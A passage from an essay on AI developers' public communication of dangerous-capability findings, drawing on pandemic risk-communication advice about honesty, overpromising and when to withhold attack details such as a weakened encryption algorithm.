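A developer can follow her advice by explaining what it has done about a finding. If it has paused internal work or hurried to replace its own encryption, readers can judge its concern from those decisions as well as from its words. If its staff think the risk is low and have changed nothing, the developer should say so too.

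Her advice works only if the experts' level of concern is right. Lanard criticised governments and the WHO for suggesting in early 2020 that containment could stop the virus from spreading. But some officials may sincerely have believed it. If so, sharing their level of concern would have spread the mistake. Developers may also be too calm, because they profit from the product and may have grown used to its dangers. Outside assessments and published disagreements, both of which STREAM encourages, let the public see when a company is unusually calm.

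Outbreak specialists also warn against promising too much. Chinese health authorities called the virus "preventable and controllable" days before the government locked down Wuhan. Lanard and Peter Sandman, another risk-communication expert, had written during the 2009 swine flu pandemic that people can become more mistrustful and alarmed when officials promise containment and then abandon it. An AI developer that calls its safeguards unbreakable takes the same risk, because the first published jailbreak will prove it wrong.

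Lanard would rather officials warn the public early about likely bad news, such as the first death, so that people are upset in advance and better prepared when it happens. The forecasts that STREAM requests could do this for AI. A developer might write that its current model is below the threshold but that the next will probably cross it. However, some people will worry about a model that turns out to be harmless.

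The Quartz article criticises officials' slogan "facts, not fear" for suggesting that people's emotions are a nuisance. A developer that called its critics hysterical would make the same mistake. It would do better to admit that the test result is worrying and then explain what people can do.

This advice comes mostly from experience, and the examples are hard to interpret. Quartz praises Singapore for its honesty. A minister there said as early as 7 February 2020 that the virus would eventually spread in the community, and Quartz notes that recoveries were outnumbering new cases. But Singapore was also tracing contacts and strictly enforcing quarantine, so its honesty may have had little to do with its early success. Within two months, the virus was spreading quickly through crowded dormitories for migrant workers.

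### When to hold details back

Leaving out facts to calm people can lead to rumours, as it did when nobody would name the encryption that AI had weakened. People may also stop believing an authority if they later learn what it hid. In the Danish and American vaccine experiments, vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

There is still a good case for withholding a method of attack. If a hospital's software has a flaw that takes ten days to repair, publishing the method on the first day gives criminals ten days to use it. Hospital managers need to know only which versions are affected, how to protect them in the meantime and when the repair will arrive. The developer should tell them this privately at once, and publish the method only when most of them have installed the repair.

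The decision is harder when the public and attackers need the same fact, such as the name of a weak encryption algorithm. Listing only the safe algorithms may still reveal the weak one. If three are in common use and the developer lists two as safe, anyone can infer that the third is weak.

In such a case the developer can reasonably keep the name secret for a while, because the harm from an attack may be permanent and much of the alarm will fade. The developer should admit that it is withholding something, explain why, and set a date for releasing more. An independent body should confirm that the danger is real and that the secrecy is necessary. These steps will not stop people from guessing, but they give people a reason to wait and make it harder for the developer to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

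The case for secrecy weakens once rumours have begun. If people are already naming the right algorithm, silence offers little protection and leaves the algorithm's users unprepared. If they are naming the wrong one, a correction could spare its users needless panic, but it would also help attackers narrow their search. Before any leak, the developer and the government should agree which rumours they will correct, because refusing to comment on one rumour after denying several others would reveal that it is true.
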